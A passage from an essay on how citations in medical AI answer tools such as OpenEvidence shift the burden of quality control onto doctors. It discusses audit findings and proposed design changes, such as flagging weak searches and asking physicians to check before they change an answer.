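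However, a company can also use citations to shift quality control onto its customers. It saves a doctor time by summarising the literature, but leaves her responsible for any mistake she would have found by reading it herself. Checking every reference in an average OpenEvidence answer from Lotan and colleagues' audit would take more than half an hour, at a minute per source. If a thousand doctors receive the same faulty citation, each has to find the fault separately, whereas the company could find it once for everyone.

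Checking sources is also hardest for doctors who know least about the subject. A GP who asks about a rare nerve disease needs the sources more than a neurologist does, but will find them harder to judge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify.

Audit is the stronger of the two reasons to have citations, but it gives companies and hospitals the job of checking them. Feedback from doctors can add to that work but not replace it. Chanda and colleagues suggest changes that would also help at the bedside. A system could flag a weak search, indicate whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same subject, and ask for an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Nobody has yet shown that these changes would have helped the physicians who gave up a right answer in 15 of those 23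 cases.
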